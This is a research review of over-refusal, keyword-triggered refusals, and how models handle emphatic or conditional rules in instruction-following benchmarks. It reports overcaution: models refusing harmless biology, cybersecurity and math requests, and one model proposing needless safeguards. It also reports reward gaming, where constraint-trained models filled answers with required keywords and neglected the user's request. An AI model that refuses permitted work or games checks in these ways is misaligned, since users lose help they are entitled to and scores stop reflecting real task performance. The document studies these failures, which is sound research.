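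Developers report much lower over-refusal rates on their own tests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless single-turn requests. A LessWrong post, *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, reports rates of 0.23% for Opus 4.5 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5's refusals mostly involved chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Anthropic claims that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

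Averages like these can hide very high refusal rates in particular fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 12 benign biology prompts, five times each, and the model refused 91.7% of the time. The sample is small, and the refusals may reflect deliberate caution about biology rather than a reaction to individual words. Over-refusal also doesn't always fall in newer models. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 over-refuses more often than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code.

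Röttger and colleagues also point out that failing a type of prompt in XSTest demonstrates a weakness, but a model that passes may still handle other prompts badly.

### Alarming words in real requests

Cybersecurity is useful for testing keyword reactions because defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others.

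Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent, but they sorted existing prompts by keyword rather than writing matched versions. A student who writes "payload" may well be asking for something closer to an attack than a student who doesn't, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the word.

Campbell and colleagues also tested how well various features predict refusals. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing scores 0.5. Keywords and claims of authorization together scored only 0.572, while embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's overall meaning, scored 0.827. They conclude that models respond to a request's general similarity to harmful content rather than to simple keywords.

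However, the keyword score is low partly because the listed words are rare. The published rates imply that only about 5% of the prompts contained one, and that these prompts accounted for about one in eight refusals. A word that nearly triples the chance of refusal but appears that rarely would score only about 0.54 on its own. The result shows that most refusals had other causes, but it doesn't show how strongly a listed word affects the chance of refusal when it appears.

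Phrases meant to reassure the model seemed to make refusals more likely. Models refused 21.8% of prompts with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders), compared with 11.6% of the rest. Removing the phrases lowered the rate to 13.7% on the same tasks. This is closer to a matched comparison, but Campbell and colleagues describe rewriting the prompts that the models had refused, and the models might have answered some of those on a second try without any change.

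### Tracing a refusal to one word

Yuan and colleagues marked the words in their prompts that they expected to cause refusals, then checked whether automatic methods would pick out the same words when applied to Llama 3.1 8B. Masking one word at a time and seeing how the output changed matched their marks with 71% accuracy. SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution across many combinations of words, reached 82%. This agreement shows that the methods find the words people suspect, but people could be wrong about which words cause refusals.

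In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) replaced the suspected trigger word and counted refusals in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Their method starts by measuring how strongly a word pushes a model toward refusing. They added a harmful word such as "bomb" to the end of one copy of a prompt and a neutral word such as "garden" to the end of another. They recorded the model's internal activity just before its reply to each copy and subtracted one recording from the other. They repeated this with 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, then averaged the differences to get a direction, which is the change in activity that the harmful words had in common.

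They then took harmless prompts that a model refused. Suppose one is "How do I kill a frozen process?" The researchers delete each word in turn and measure how far the model's activity moves back along the direction. If deleting "kill" moves it furthest, they suspect that "kill" triggers the refusal. Another model proposes a synonym without harmful associations, such as "end", and the researchers collect ten replies to each version of the prompt. As a control, they replace a word whose deletion barely moves the activity, perhaps "frozen" with "stuck". They use the internal measurements only to choose which words to replace, then test whether the model refuses less often.

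Replacing the suspected word lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing a control word changed it by at most 2 points. The models tended to refuse the prompts used in the test, so these figures don't describe ordinary requests.

Some replacements also changed what the prompt was asking for. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna compare the versions, it accepted only 61% of them as the same request, while Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 79%. On the versions GPT-6 Luna accepted, the replacement lowered refusals by 2 to 16 points. A real effect remains, but part of the original 28 points probably came from making the requests milder. Any test that uses synonyms has this problem, since two words seldom mean exactly the same thing.

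### How much of the sentence still counts?

The same experiments are good evidence that models don't respond to words in isolation. In XSTest, "kill" was the word most suspected of triggering refusals in both safe and unsafe questions, but the models' activity along the direction was nearly always higher for the unsafe ones, with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.998. The models evidently could largely distinguish "kill a process" from "kill a person", though "kill" could still raise the chance of a refusal.

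Zhang and colleagues also scored 71,583 words by adding each one to the end of a set of prompts and measuring the shift. For Qwen3.5-4B, the word rankings from two halves of the same set were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.95. But a word's effect depended on the kind of prompt it was added to. The correlation was only 0.32 between the ranking from prompts the model tended to refuse and the ranking from prompts it nearly always answered, and "bomb" fell from the 97th percentile in the first to the 70th in the second.

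In the most dramatic result, adding the ten highest-scoring words, mainly sexual terms and slurs, to harmless prompts raised refusals by 37 points compared with adding neutral words. But 98.6% of the refusals treated the added word as part of the request. The model was responding to what the prompt seemed to mean with that word included, as a human reader might, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks that single words trigger refusals regardless of meaning.

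Words suggesting an educational, professional or fictional purpose did not reliably lower refusals, although the researchers had guessed that they would. Refusals did fall with words such as "poetic" and "whimsical", probably because the model treated them as a request for a different kind of answer.

The casing study found that capitalized answers attracted more attention. In Qwen3.5-4B, however, harmful words had a clear effect on refusals even though they received no more attention than neutral ones just before the reply. Later processing inside the model's layers produced most of that effect. If emphasis worked in a similar way, measuring attention weights could miss its effect.

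### How training can tie harmless wording to refusal

Safety training can create such associations as a side effect. Developers train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, but most of the words in those requests are harmless. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested whether a model learns to refuse the harmless part as well. In one example, GPT-4o rewrote a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents as a request to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally.

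A version of Llama 3 8B modified to refuse very little turned down 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests before safety training. After training on a mixture of refusals and ordinary helpful answers, it refused 71.4%. The researchers then reworded the requests in three stages, each further from the training examples. By the last stage, the filing cabinet request had become a general question about obtaining office documents, and the model refused 45.4% of the reworded requests.

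Comparing the model before and after training gives good evidence that the training caused the refusals, but this training was unusually crude. With a standard set of about 22,000 helpful examples mixed in, the model came to refuse almost 96% of grade-school math problems, which no current commercial model does. When the researchers replaced those examples with only 248 harmless requests worded like the harmful ones, the refusal rate on the math problems fell to 1%, because the model had now seen similar wording both answered and refused.

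The associations involved whole phrases and situations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of single words. It does show how a model can learn to respond to a cue instead of the meaning when the two rarely appear separately in its training examples.

### Scoring words that carry no danger

In *Think or Step-by-Step?*, Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025) measured the influence of ordinary words in seven prompts that people use to improve a model's answers, such as "Let's think step-by-step". They replaced each word with synonyms or related words, and also left it out. After discarding versions that made little sense, they had about nine per word.

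The researchers gave a model the original and altered prompts with 150 questions from each dataset. For questions with a definite answer, a word's ZIP score is the percentage of altered prompts that changed the model's answer, averaged over the questions. If a word has two alternatives and one of them changes the answer to a question, the word scores 50 on that question. They also ran the original prompt repeatedly for comparison.

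The ZIP score was tested on 20 prompts written so that the most important word was obvious, such as "Say the word green". With GPT-4o mini, it identified that word in 18 of them. LIME, an older method that only removes words, identified it in 12.

In the prompt "Let's think step-by-step", the word "step-by-step" scored 28.4 for GPT-4o mini on algebra questions but 5.8 on easier math problems. Gohari Sadr and colleagues take such differences as evidence that prompts matter more on difficult tasks. But a model's answers to difficult questions also vary more between identical runs, which raises every word's score. In another prompt, "answer", "sure" and "right" scored 27.7, 27.6 and 26.4 on the algebra questions. Such similar scores for such different words suggest that much of each score may come from this variation between runs.

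The researchers also asked 15 people to choose up to three important words in each prompt. For "Let's think step-by-step", GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo matched these choices fairly well, while Llama 2 matched them least. The people and the models all gave "step-by-step" a lot of weight. On one set of reasoning questions, only one word had a statistically significant effect on each GPT model, compared with two or three for the open models Llama 2 and Mixtral.

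People only partly agreed on which words to select, with an average overlap of 47%. They were also choosing words they thought would help solve a task, while the ZIP score counts any change in the answer, for better or worse. A word can therefore be highly influential without being helpful, and human intuition is a poor guide to whether an influential word helps. In one case, removing "step-by-step" from "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" improved GPT-4o mini's accuracy.

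ZIP scores don't separate a reaction to a word from an understanding of it, because many of the replacements change the meaning. Near-synonyms are more revealing. Replacing "irrelevant" with "unrelated" in an instruction to ignore irrelevant information led GPT-4o mini to overlook numbers written as words, though a person would be unlikely to read the two instructions so differently.

### What carries over to "NEVER" and "CRITICAL"

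Models could learn to react to emphasis as they do to alarming words. If most capitalized rules in a model's training examples applied to the request at hand, the model might learn to carry out a capitalized rule without checking whether its condition was met. Xue and colleagues' model similarly learned to refuse requests that mentioned a filing cabinet. In a related case, Park and colleagues found that "must" makes models classify umbrella advice as an obligation. But nobody has shown that training makes models respond to capitals this way.

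The main reason for doubt is that emphasis markers aren't tied to a topic. "Bomb" suggests a dangerous subject, and developers train models to refuse requests about dangerous subjects, but "CRITICAL" can appear above a rule about anything, from deleting files to formatting dates. Refusals also resemble one another whatever the request, which allowed Zhang and colleagues to find one direction for them. But emphasis might make a model search more under one rule and write less under another, so there may be no single response to look for.

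Zhang and colleagues' results can't supply the missing evidence. They included common English words in lowercase among their candidates but didn't test capitals. Even a high score for "never" would show only that the word pushes a model toward refusing, not that it makes the model apply a rule too widely.

The matched pairs also work for emphatic words. Unlike "kill," "never" seldom has a harmless second meaning, but it can appear in a sentence that isn't a rule, such as "We have never raised our prices." So can "critical," as in the earlier insurance example. A tester could include the plain instruction "Use the search tool when a question needs current information" in every version, then make these changes.

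| Version | Change to the system prompt |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | "CRITICAL:" in front of the instruction |
| C | Adds "Our critical illness policy covers 40 conditions." |
| D | Adds "Our serious illness policy covers 40 conditions." |

The tester would ask each version the same questions, none of which needs a search. More searches under B than A would show that the label, including its capitals, has an effect. More searches under C than D would suggest a reaction to the word itself. One pair wouldn't be enough, since "critical illness" is also a technical term that a model might look up. The tester would also need to try other uses, such as "critical acclaim", and include a control that swaps an unimportant word, such as "covers" for "includes".

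A tester would need nearly 800 independent replies per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in needless searches from 12% to 17% at the usual 5% significance level. Asking 80 questions ten times each would give about as many replies but less information, because repeated answers to the same question tend to be alike.

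## Do instruction-following benchmarks miss overreaction, or encourage it?

Most instruction-following benchmarks can't detect when a model applies a rule too widely, because they score a rule only in cases where it applies. The main ones also don't compare an emphatic rule with a plain version of the same rule. It is less certain whether benchmarks encourage overreaction. Developers can train a model on the same automatic checks, and small open models trained this way have produced answers that satisfy a constraint but neglect the task. But no published experiment shows that such training makes a model apply rules outside their scope or react more strongly to capitals.

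### How IFEval scores an answer

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval because human judges are slow and expensive and model judges can be wrong. IFEval uses 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or avoiding commas. Each of its 541 prompts combines a task with one or more of these instructions.

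One prompt contains a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, a request for the name, location and year, and the instruction "Use less than 487 words." The sample response is "(1) Name: John Gamgee (2) Location: London, England (3) Year: 1876". The program checks only the word limit. The response has 11 words, counting the numbered labels, so it passes. The one-word answer "Gamgee" or a wrong name would also pass.

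IFEval reports the share of instructions followed and the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.6% and 76.9% on these measures. A looser version of each score allows for small differences in presentation. The program also checks the response with its asterisks, first line, last line or any combination of these removed, and accepts the response if any version passes. A model that puts a required closing phrase in bold therefore doesn't lose the point.

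These checks do catch some kinds of excess, such as writing seven bullet points when told to write exactly five. But they don't lower a model's score for reacting to a word limit by leaving out most of what the user needs.

IFEval also uses a little emphasis in its instructions. Its template for the language of a response begins "Your ENTIRE response should be in", while its template for an all-lowercase response has "entire" in lowercase. Comparing scores on these two instructions would not show the effect of capitals, because writing in Hindi and writing in lowercase are different tasks.

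### A model that always obeys

Suppose a pharmacy chatbot's system prompt includes this rule: "If the user asks about a medicine, finish with the exact phrase 'Ask a pharmacist.'" An IFEval-style test would use only questions about medicines. A model that adds the phrase to every answer, including answers about opening hours, would score 100%.

A tester could add an equal number of questions about other subjects and mark those answers correct only if they leave the phrase out. The table compares three invented models on 100 questions of each kind. The careful model adds the phrase to 90 answers about medicines and 4 about other subjects.

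| Invented model | Score on medicine questions | Score on all 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always adds the phrase | 100% | 50% |
| Careful | 90% | 93% |
| Never adds the phrase | 0% | 50% |

The indiscriminate model scores higher than the careful one on the usual test and lower on the fuller one. With equal numbers of medicine questions and other questions, any model that ignores the subject scores 50% on average, however often it adds the phrase. If it adds the phrase with probability p, it gets a share p of the medicine questions right and a share 1 − p of the others.

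Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. If only 5% of the pharmacy's questions concern medicines, a model that never adds the phrase is right 95% of the time, compared with 95.7% for the careful model. A tester should therefore report results for the two kinds of question separately, as in the earlier log-odds example.

### What newer benchmarks leave out

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, a benchmark with 58 new constraints and 300 prompts. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it, although many models, including small ones, scored above 80% on IFEval. The researchers conclude that developers have fitted their models too closely to IFEval's 25 types of instruction. Part of the gap could also be due to difficulty, since the researchers chose challenging constraints,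 such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

Annotators also checked that each constraint suited its prompt, so that a constraint about code, for example, would not accompany a request for a summary. This is sensible for testing whether models follow instructions, but it removes the mismatched cases that would show whether a model applies every rule it is given, even irrelevant ones.

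Other tests make the task harder by adding rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026; a July preprint, not peer reviewed) asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always the same, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of trials with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. The other four models were also at or near zero by 80 rules.

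A model can score zero here and still follow most of the rules. If it follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will follow all 80 in 1.7% of its responses (0.95^80 ≈ 0.017). Because every rule applied to every essay, Eliav could count the rules that models neglected but not the rules they applied too widely.

Eliav presented the rules as markdown, plain text, prose or a table. Most models followed them about equally well in markdown and plain text. Each format applied to the whole list, so the comparison can't show what happens when one rule stands out. A writer who fears that a model will overlook the most important of 80 rules may well put that one in capitals. Eliav has released the code, so a researcher could capitalize one rule at a time in the same test and see whether models follow that rule more often and the other 79 less often.

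Agents, which use tools to carry out longer tasks, often have rules that apply only under certain conditions. For *AGENTIF* (2025), Qi, Peng and colleagues took the system prompts of 50 real agents, including Cursor, and wrote user requests to go with them. The resulting 707 instructions average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. GPT-4o satisfied 58.0% of the constraints stated outright but only 35.1% of the conditional ones.

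For each conditional rule, the scoring procedure checks whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, the procedure leaves the rule out of the score. A model that carries out the rule anyway, like the pharmacy assistant that tells everyone to ask a pharmacist, loses no points.

Qi and colleagues also investigated why models failed conditional rules. They removed the condition from each failed rule and ran the model again. In more than 30% of cases the model now complied, and they concluded that it had misjudged the condition the first time. Because the scoring leaves out rules whose conditions don't hold, these were all cases in which the model should have acted and didn't. A developer who used this benchmark to tune a prompt would see any benefit of stronger wording but little of any overreaction it caused.

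The benchmark does penalize a model for using a tool that the prompt explicitly forbids. It could cover more kinds of overreach fairly easily, since it already determines whether each condition holds. But not every extra action is a mistake. One of the paper's examples is a rule to include the keyword "paper" if the output exceeds 100 words. Probably nobody would mind if the word also appeared in a 60-word response. The testers would have to decide for each rule whether its writer would object to the extra action.

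*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer et al., 2026) comes closer to testing scope. Models write a document with several sections and must follow constraints attached to individual sections. In one example, the section on the history of the Ice Hockey World Championships must be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 on documents of this kind.

However, the program checks each constraint only in its own section. A model that wrote the whole document in German would still pass the German constraint. It might lose points if another section required a different language, but nothing directly measures whether the German spread. Goldstein and colleagues could measure this by running the same language check on the sections that have no language constraint.

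Some benchmarks test for the opposite of overreaction. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models can follow instructions that go against the conventions they learned in training. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, July 2026) gave Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters familiar tasks with unusual instructions, such as choosing a wrong option in a multiple-choice test or doubling the answer to a math problem. It measured how often a model gave the normal answer anyway, counting only questions the model could answer correctly under the normal instruction.

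On a set of reading questions for middle-school students, the smallest model ignored the unusual instruction 95.7% of the time and the largest 4.2%. But on one set of math problems, the largest model ignored the instruction more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did. The unusual instruction applied to every question, so a model could not lose points by following it where it didn't apply.

### Tests in which a rule can misfire

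*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) measures rules applied where they don't belong. The models had to copy a text made of random words while replacing certain words with others. For example, a model might be told to replace "river" with "candle". If it also replaces "window" with "candle", and no rule covers "window", that is a misfire. Because the text is meaningless, the extra replacement can't be justified as a guess about what the writer would have wanted.

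An earlier study with the same kind of task, *Instruction Capacity* (2026), scored only the words that the rules covered. It found that each doubling of the number of rules lowered the log-odds of a correct replacement by about 0.43. Another researcher, Dipankar Sarkar, then reanalyzed the published answers from GPT-4o mini, using the 38% in which every line kept its original number of words. Of these, 66% of the answers in which the model changed words that no rule covered had every required replacement right, so the earlier scoring would have treated them as perfect.

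Kutomanov later matched all the answers to the original text word by word. GPT-4o mini failed to make the right replacement for 5.4% of the words that a rule covered and misfired on 0.66% of the others. But the other words were about nine times as numerous, so there were more misfires (roughly 33,000) than failed replacements (roughly 29,000). Similarly, if a rule applies to few requests, even a low rate of unwanted actions can account for most of the mistakes.

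One fault can also become less common as the other becomes more common. For two small Gemini models, Kutomanov estimates that the odds of a failed replacement are lower, and the odds of a misfire higher, when rules cover all the words rather than very few. A benchmark that scored only the required replacements would show an improvement. These experiments varied the number of rules, the length of the text and the share of words covered by rules, but not emphasis.

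*Test, then Route* (2026) uses rules with two outcomes, such as refusing requests for medical advice and answering all others. A model that always refused would get the other requests wrong. In one version of the experiment, Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, followed the rule correctly 96.4% of the time. But these rules cover both cases, so they are easier to interpret than "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...", which covers only one.

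Researchers can also penalize excess directly if they know the smallest change that a task requires. Kutomanov describes a test by Zhu and colleagues in which models repaired faulty programs. GPT-5.5 fixed 82.3% of them at a high reasoning setting, but it did more than four times as much unnecessary editing as Claude Opus 4.7. A plain instruction to preserve the original code reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 on the study's scale. A test that checked only whether the repaired programs worked would have missed the unnecessary edits.

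| Work | What it scores | Does applying a rule too widely cost points? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, from Zhou and colleagues | Checkable instructions in short prompts | No |
| IFBench, from Pyatkin and colleagues | New and harder constraints of the same kind | No |
| Eliav | Essays under 10 to 160 rules | No |
| AgentIF, from Qi and colleagues | Rules in real agents' prompts | Only if the prompt forbids the action |
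| LIFT-Bench, from Goldstein and colleagues | Constraints on individual sections | Only if it breaks another section's constraints |
| Farajidizaji and Raina | Unusual instructions for familiar tasks | No |
| Kutomanov | Word replacement in random text | Yes |

### Rewarding a model for passing the checks

Developers can also use a program that checks constraints to train a model to satisfy them. They do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries various responses and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. When a program can check the responses, developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

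Pyatkin and colleagues built their training prompts by adding constraints to ordinary requests. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a program scored them. If a prompt has one constraint and 4 of the 16 responses satisfy it, those 4 score 1 and the other 12 score 0, for an average of 0.25. The training method, GRPO, compares each response with this average, so it makes the 4 more likely and the 12 less likely. With several constraints, the reward is a weighted sum, R = Σ w_i v_i, where v_i is the result of check i and w_i is its weight.

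This reward doesn't depend on whether the response does what the user asked. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and requires at least 972 words, several keywords and at least six highlighted passages. The trained model's response, as printed, consists of the required keywords repeated over and over in bold.

The table gives scores for Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, partway through training and after two kinds of reinforcement learning. AlpacaEval 2 measures the quality of answers to general requests.

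| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward for constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward for constraints and quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Rewarding only constraint satisfaction raised both instruction-following scores but reduced general quality, as measured by AlpacaEval, by about a third. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate responses to the benchmark prompts with the constraints hidden, and the responses written before constraint training scored higher. That comparison exaggerates the problem, since a recipe that never uses the same word twice will look strange to a judge that can't see that the user asked for it. The AlpacaEval result is stronger evidence because its requests don't come from the constraint benchmarks.

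The quality reward in the last row comes from a second model that rates each response. With a single constraint worth 1 point, a response that satisfies it scores 2 if the rating is above a threshold and 0.5 if it isn't. A response that breaks the constraint scores 0, however good it is. A page of repeated keywords that satisfied the constraint would therefore score higher than an excellent answer that missed it, though lower than a good answer that satisfied it.

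Goldstein and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the training set released with IFBench. After 180 training steps, the model was earning the maximum reward, but its median response on separate test prompts had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. After 390 steps, the median was 18 words. Some responses during training contained only the words that the constraints required.

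They also trained the model on their own data, where most of the reward depends on whether the response covers the requested content. Its responses did not shrink in this way, even when the prompts had the same form as IFTrain's and no separate sections. The topics still differed from IFTrain's, but this is fairly good evidence that the missing reward for content caused the shrinking.

In a loose sense, these models overreacted. The flower shop's owner wanted advice that included certain words, and the model treated the words as the whole request. But every constraint applied to its prompt, so the results don't show that the model would follow a rule when its condition wasn't met. The researchers also didn't compare emphatic constraints with plain ones.

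The problem could spread because, if every rule in the training prompts applies, a model that follows any rule it sees gets as much reward as one that first checks whether the rule is relevant. In the earlier refusal experiment, Xue and colleagues reduced a similar problem by adding harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. Developers could likewise include conditional rules that don't apply and reward the model for ignoring them.

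Commercial developers may already do this. Pyatkin and colleagues note that most model developers report IFEval scores and that many describe how they improve them, most often by training on synthetic examples. Reporting the scores gives them a reason to train for obedience, but this evidence doesn't show what Anthropic or OpenAI put in the training data of the models that software developers complain about.

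### New training or old prompts?

A simpler explanation, also found in the developers' guides, is that the models improved but the prompts weren't updated. On this account, nothing is wrong with how the newer model interprets rules or capitals, and it just needs less emphasis than its predecessor did.

Both explanations predict that an old emphatic prompt will make a new model do too much, and that softening the prompt will help. Developers' reports of overtriggering therefore can't show which explanation is right. The two explanations make different predictions under other conditions.

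| Comparison | If constraint training is the cause | If old prompts are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A new, plainly worded prompt on the newer model | The model still applies some rules too widely | The problem largely disappears |
| The same model before and after constraint training | It becomes worse at telling when a rule applies, or reacts more to emphasis | It may obey more often, but does neither of these |
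| The effect of capitals on older and newer models, in log-odds | Larger in newer models with this training | About the same |

The second explanation fits the evidence that larger models are better at obeying plain instructions. Farajidizaji and Raina found that large Qwen models were far more obedient than small ones, so a prompt forceful enough for the smallest would be needlessly forceful for the largest. They also found that the wording of the instruction affected obedience most in models of intermediate size, which were between mostly ignoring it and mostly following it, as the earlier log-odds arithmetic predicts. But these models differ in size and belong to one generation, while developers complain about moving from one release to the next.

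Newer training doesn't always make models more obedient, either. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) compared models before and after training that focused on reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B scored 90.4% on IFEval, and a reasoning model built from it scored 78.7%. For Qwen2.5-32B, the score fell from 81.0% to 58.0%. If old prompts cause overtriggering, a developer who moved to one of these reasoning models should see less of it and might need stronger wording.

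*Phantom Guardrails* (2026) shows that wording alone can cause unnecessary action. A model reviewed records of board games and could propose new safeguards for the program that played them. Every recorded move was legal, so the right response was to propose nothing, but the system message falsely described the games as failing. The model proposed needless safeguards at a rate of 0.25. Either changing one sentence of the instruction or adding one to the description of the rules reduced that rate to zero. However, the model was reacting to the meaning of the false statement, not to emphasis.

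The before-and-after comparisons by Pyatkin and colleagues and Goldstein and colleagues are the best evidence that constraint training changes a model's priorities. A result from AgentIF counts slightly against the idea that all such training makes models carry out every rule, even when its condition isn't met. Two 7-billion-parameter models that academic researchers had trained specifically to follow instructions satisfied 24.3% and 27.0% of the conditional rules that applied, compared with 29.2% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general model of the same size. Models that carried out every rule should have done well on this measure. Neither model's training used reinforcement learning with automatic checks, though, so that method might have a different effect.

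No published evidence distinguishes between the two explanations. Researchers could test a single model before and after constraint training, using instructions with and without emphasis, as proposed earlier for comparing older and newer models. Pyatkin and colleagues have released their training prompts and code, so the experiment is feasible with small open models.

The answer might be a mixture of the two. Constraint training could have made newer models so obedient that they overreact to the old prompts, without weakening their ability to tell when a rule applies. In that case, rewriting the prompts would be enough. If the training also weakened that ability, the models would sometimes misapply even a calm, carefully worded rule, and only their developers could fix that.

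## When is emphasis evidence of what the writer wants?

Emphasis is good evidence that a writer means a rule strictly if the writer emphasizes only strict rules. Some technical standards do this by defining "MUST" in capitals as an absolute requirement. Ordinary prompts have no such convention, so capitals can deserve a lot of weight from one writer and very little from another. Even from a careful writer, capitals don't show why a rule matters or where it stops applying.

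### The case for responding to capitals

The rules in a long prompt vary widely in importance, and capitals are an easy way to show which matter most. Suppose a travel agency's system prompt has 40 rules, and only one uses capitals: "NEVER book a non-refundable fare without asking." A model that ignored the capitals could still follow all 40 rules, but it would miss the evidence that this one worried the writer most.

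The ranking matters most when a model can't satisfy every rule. In Eliav's tests, hardly any essays followed all 80 rules. If the travel agency's model is going to miss something, the writer would much rather it left out the preferred greeting than broke the rule about fares. Capitals can also help when rules conflict. If the model also has a rule to complete bookings without unnecessary questions, the capitals are a reason to ask about the fare anyway.

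Park and colleagues make a similar allowance for "must". Both people and models are more likely to see an obligation in a sentence that contains the word. The researchers call this a keyword effect and don't consider it an error. They call it bias only when the word leads a model to see an obligation where people see none. By the same reasoning, a model that takes more care over a capitalized rule is using information the writer supplied.

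### Standards that define "MUST"

The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards for the internet in documents called RFCs. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), which engineers usually call RFC 2119, gave several words fixed meanings for use in these documents.

| Word | Synonyms | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| MUST | REQUIRED, SHALL | An absolute requirement |
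| SHOULD | RECOMMENDED | There may be valid reasons to ignore it in particular circumstances, after weighing the consequences |
| MAY | OPTIONAL | Truly optional |

Bradner wrote that these words were "often capitalized", which left readers unsure what a lowercase "must" meant. *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017; RFC 8174) settled this by giving the words their special meanings only in capitals and their normal English meanings in lowercase. Authors who rely on these definitions say so near the beginning of their documents.

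In a document with that sentence, capitals change what the text requires as well as adding emphasis. Changing "MUST" to "must" removes the guarantee that the requirement is absolute. But the rule doesn't become optional, because, as Leiba points out, text can be binding without using any of the defined words.

Bradner also tells authors to use the words sparingly, only where they are needed for systems to work together or to prevent harm, and not to impose a favorite method. This restraint helps keep the capitals informative, but it is hard to maintain. Bradner writes in one sentence that authors "must" use these words with care, and in the next that they "MUST" use them only where necessary. Under Leiba's later rule, only the second would be an absolute requirement, though Bradner gives no sign of meaning the first less seriously.

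ISO 29148, a standard for writing engineering requirements, uses "shall" for what is mandatory, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permission. *ReqSeek* (2026), a paper on finding requirements automatically, adds that a requirement must also state an obligation that somebody could verify. "The software shall be excellent" doesn't qualify, because an engineer couldn't check it.

Writers can set up a similar agreement with AI agents. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) describes a file that lists a website's rules for agents in Bradner's vocabulary. A site could prohibit unsolicited messages with "MUST NOT" and discourage automated bulk bookings with "SHOULD NOT", and an agent could rely on the wording to tell which action is forbidden and which is only discouraged.

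Most prompts contain no explanation of what their capitals mean. A developer could define them, but that may not help much without clearer instructions. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, tested DeepSeek V3.2, a large open model, on written business procedures. Rewriting the procedures in the style of RFC 2119 raised the model's average success rate from 60.8% to 82.6%, but the rewrite also matched each step to an exact tool, set thresholds for decisions and covered unusual cases. Early experiments that converted only the keywords produced negligible improvement, though the researchers give no figures.

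Using the defined words didn't guarantee that models would follow the instructions either. Schabert and Peters tested four models on a procedure for checking business customers, with all instructions written in the RFC 2119 style. Depending on the model, between 31% and 49% of correct answers came without the prescribed verification.

### How much should a capitalized rule count?

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a rule is strict once a reader has seen that it is in capitals:

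P(strict | capitals) = P(capitals | strict) × P(strict) / P(capitals)

Suppose one rule in five is strict, meaning its writer would accept no exceptions. A selective writer capitalizes 90% of her strict rules and 10% of her loose ones. Out of 100 rules, she capitalizes 18 strict ones and 8 loose ones, so a capitalized rule has an 18 in 26 chance of being strict, or 69%. A heavy user of capitals also capitalizes 90% of his strict rules, but 70% of his loose ones. He capitalizes 18 strict rules and 56 loose ones, so the chance falls to 18 in 74, or 24%.

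| Invented writer | Strict rules in capitals | Loose rules in capitals | Chance that a capitalized rule is strict | Chance that a plain rule is strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 69% | 3% |
| Heavy user | 18 of 20 | 56 of 80 | 24% | 8% |

The selective writer's capitals add about 2.2 to the log-odds that a rule is strict (ln 0.9/0.1), while the heavy user's add only 0.25 (ln 0.9/0.7). A model that gave every capitalized rule the same boost would therefore misjudge at least one of these writers. The absence of capitals is more informative than their presence for the heavy user, lowering the log-odds by 1.1, because he rarely writes a strict rule without them.

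Writers can have good reasons for using a lot of emphasis. Developers often capitalized a rule because an older model kept ignoring it, so the capitals may reflect that model's failures and be weak evidence of the rule's importance. Emphasis that applies to everything is even less informative. For example, Claude Code includes a notice that the model must follow a project's instruction file exactly. The notice covers every line of the file, so it can't show which lines are strict.

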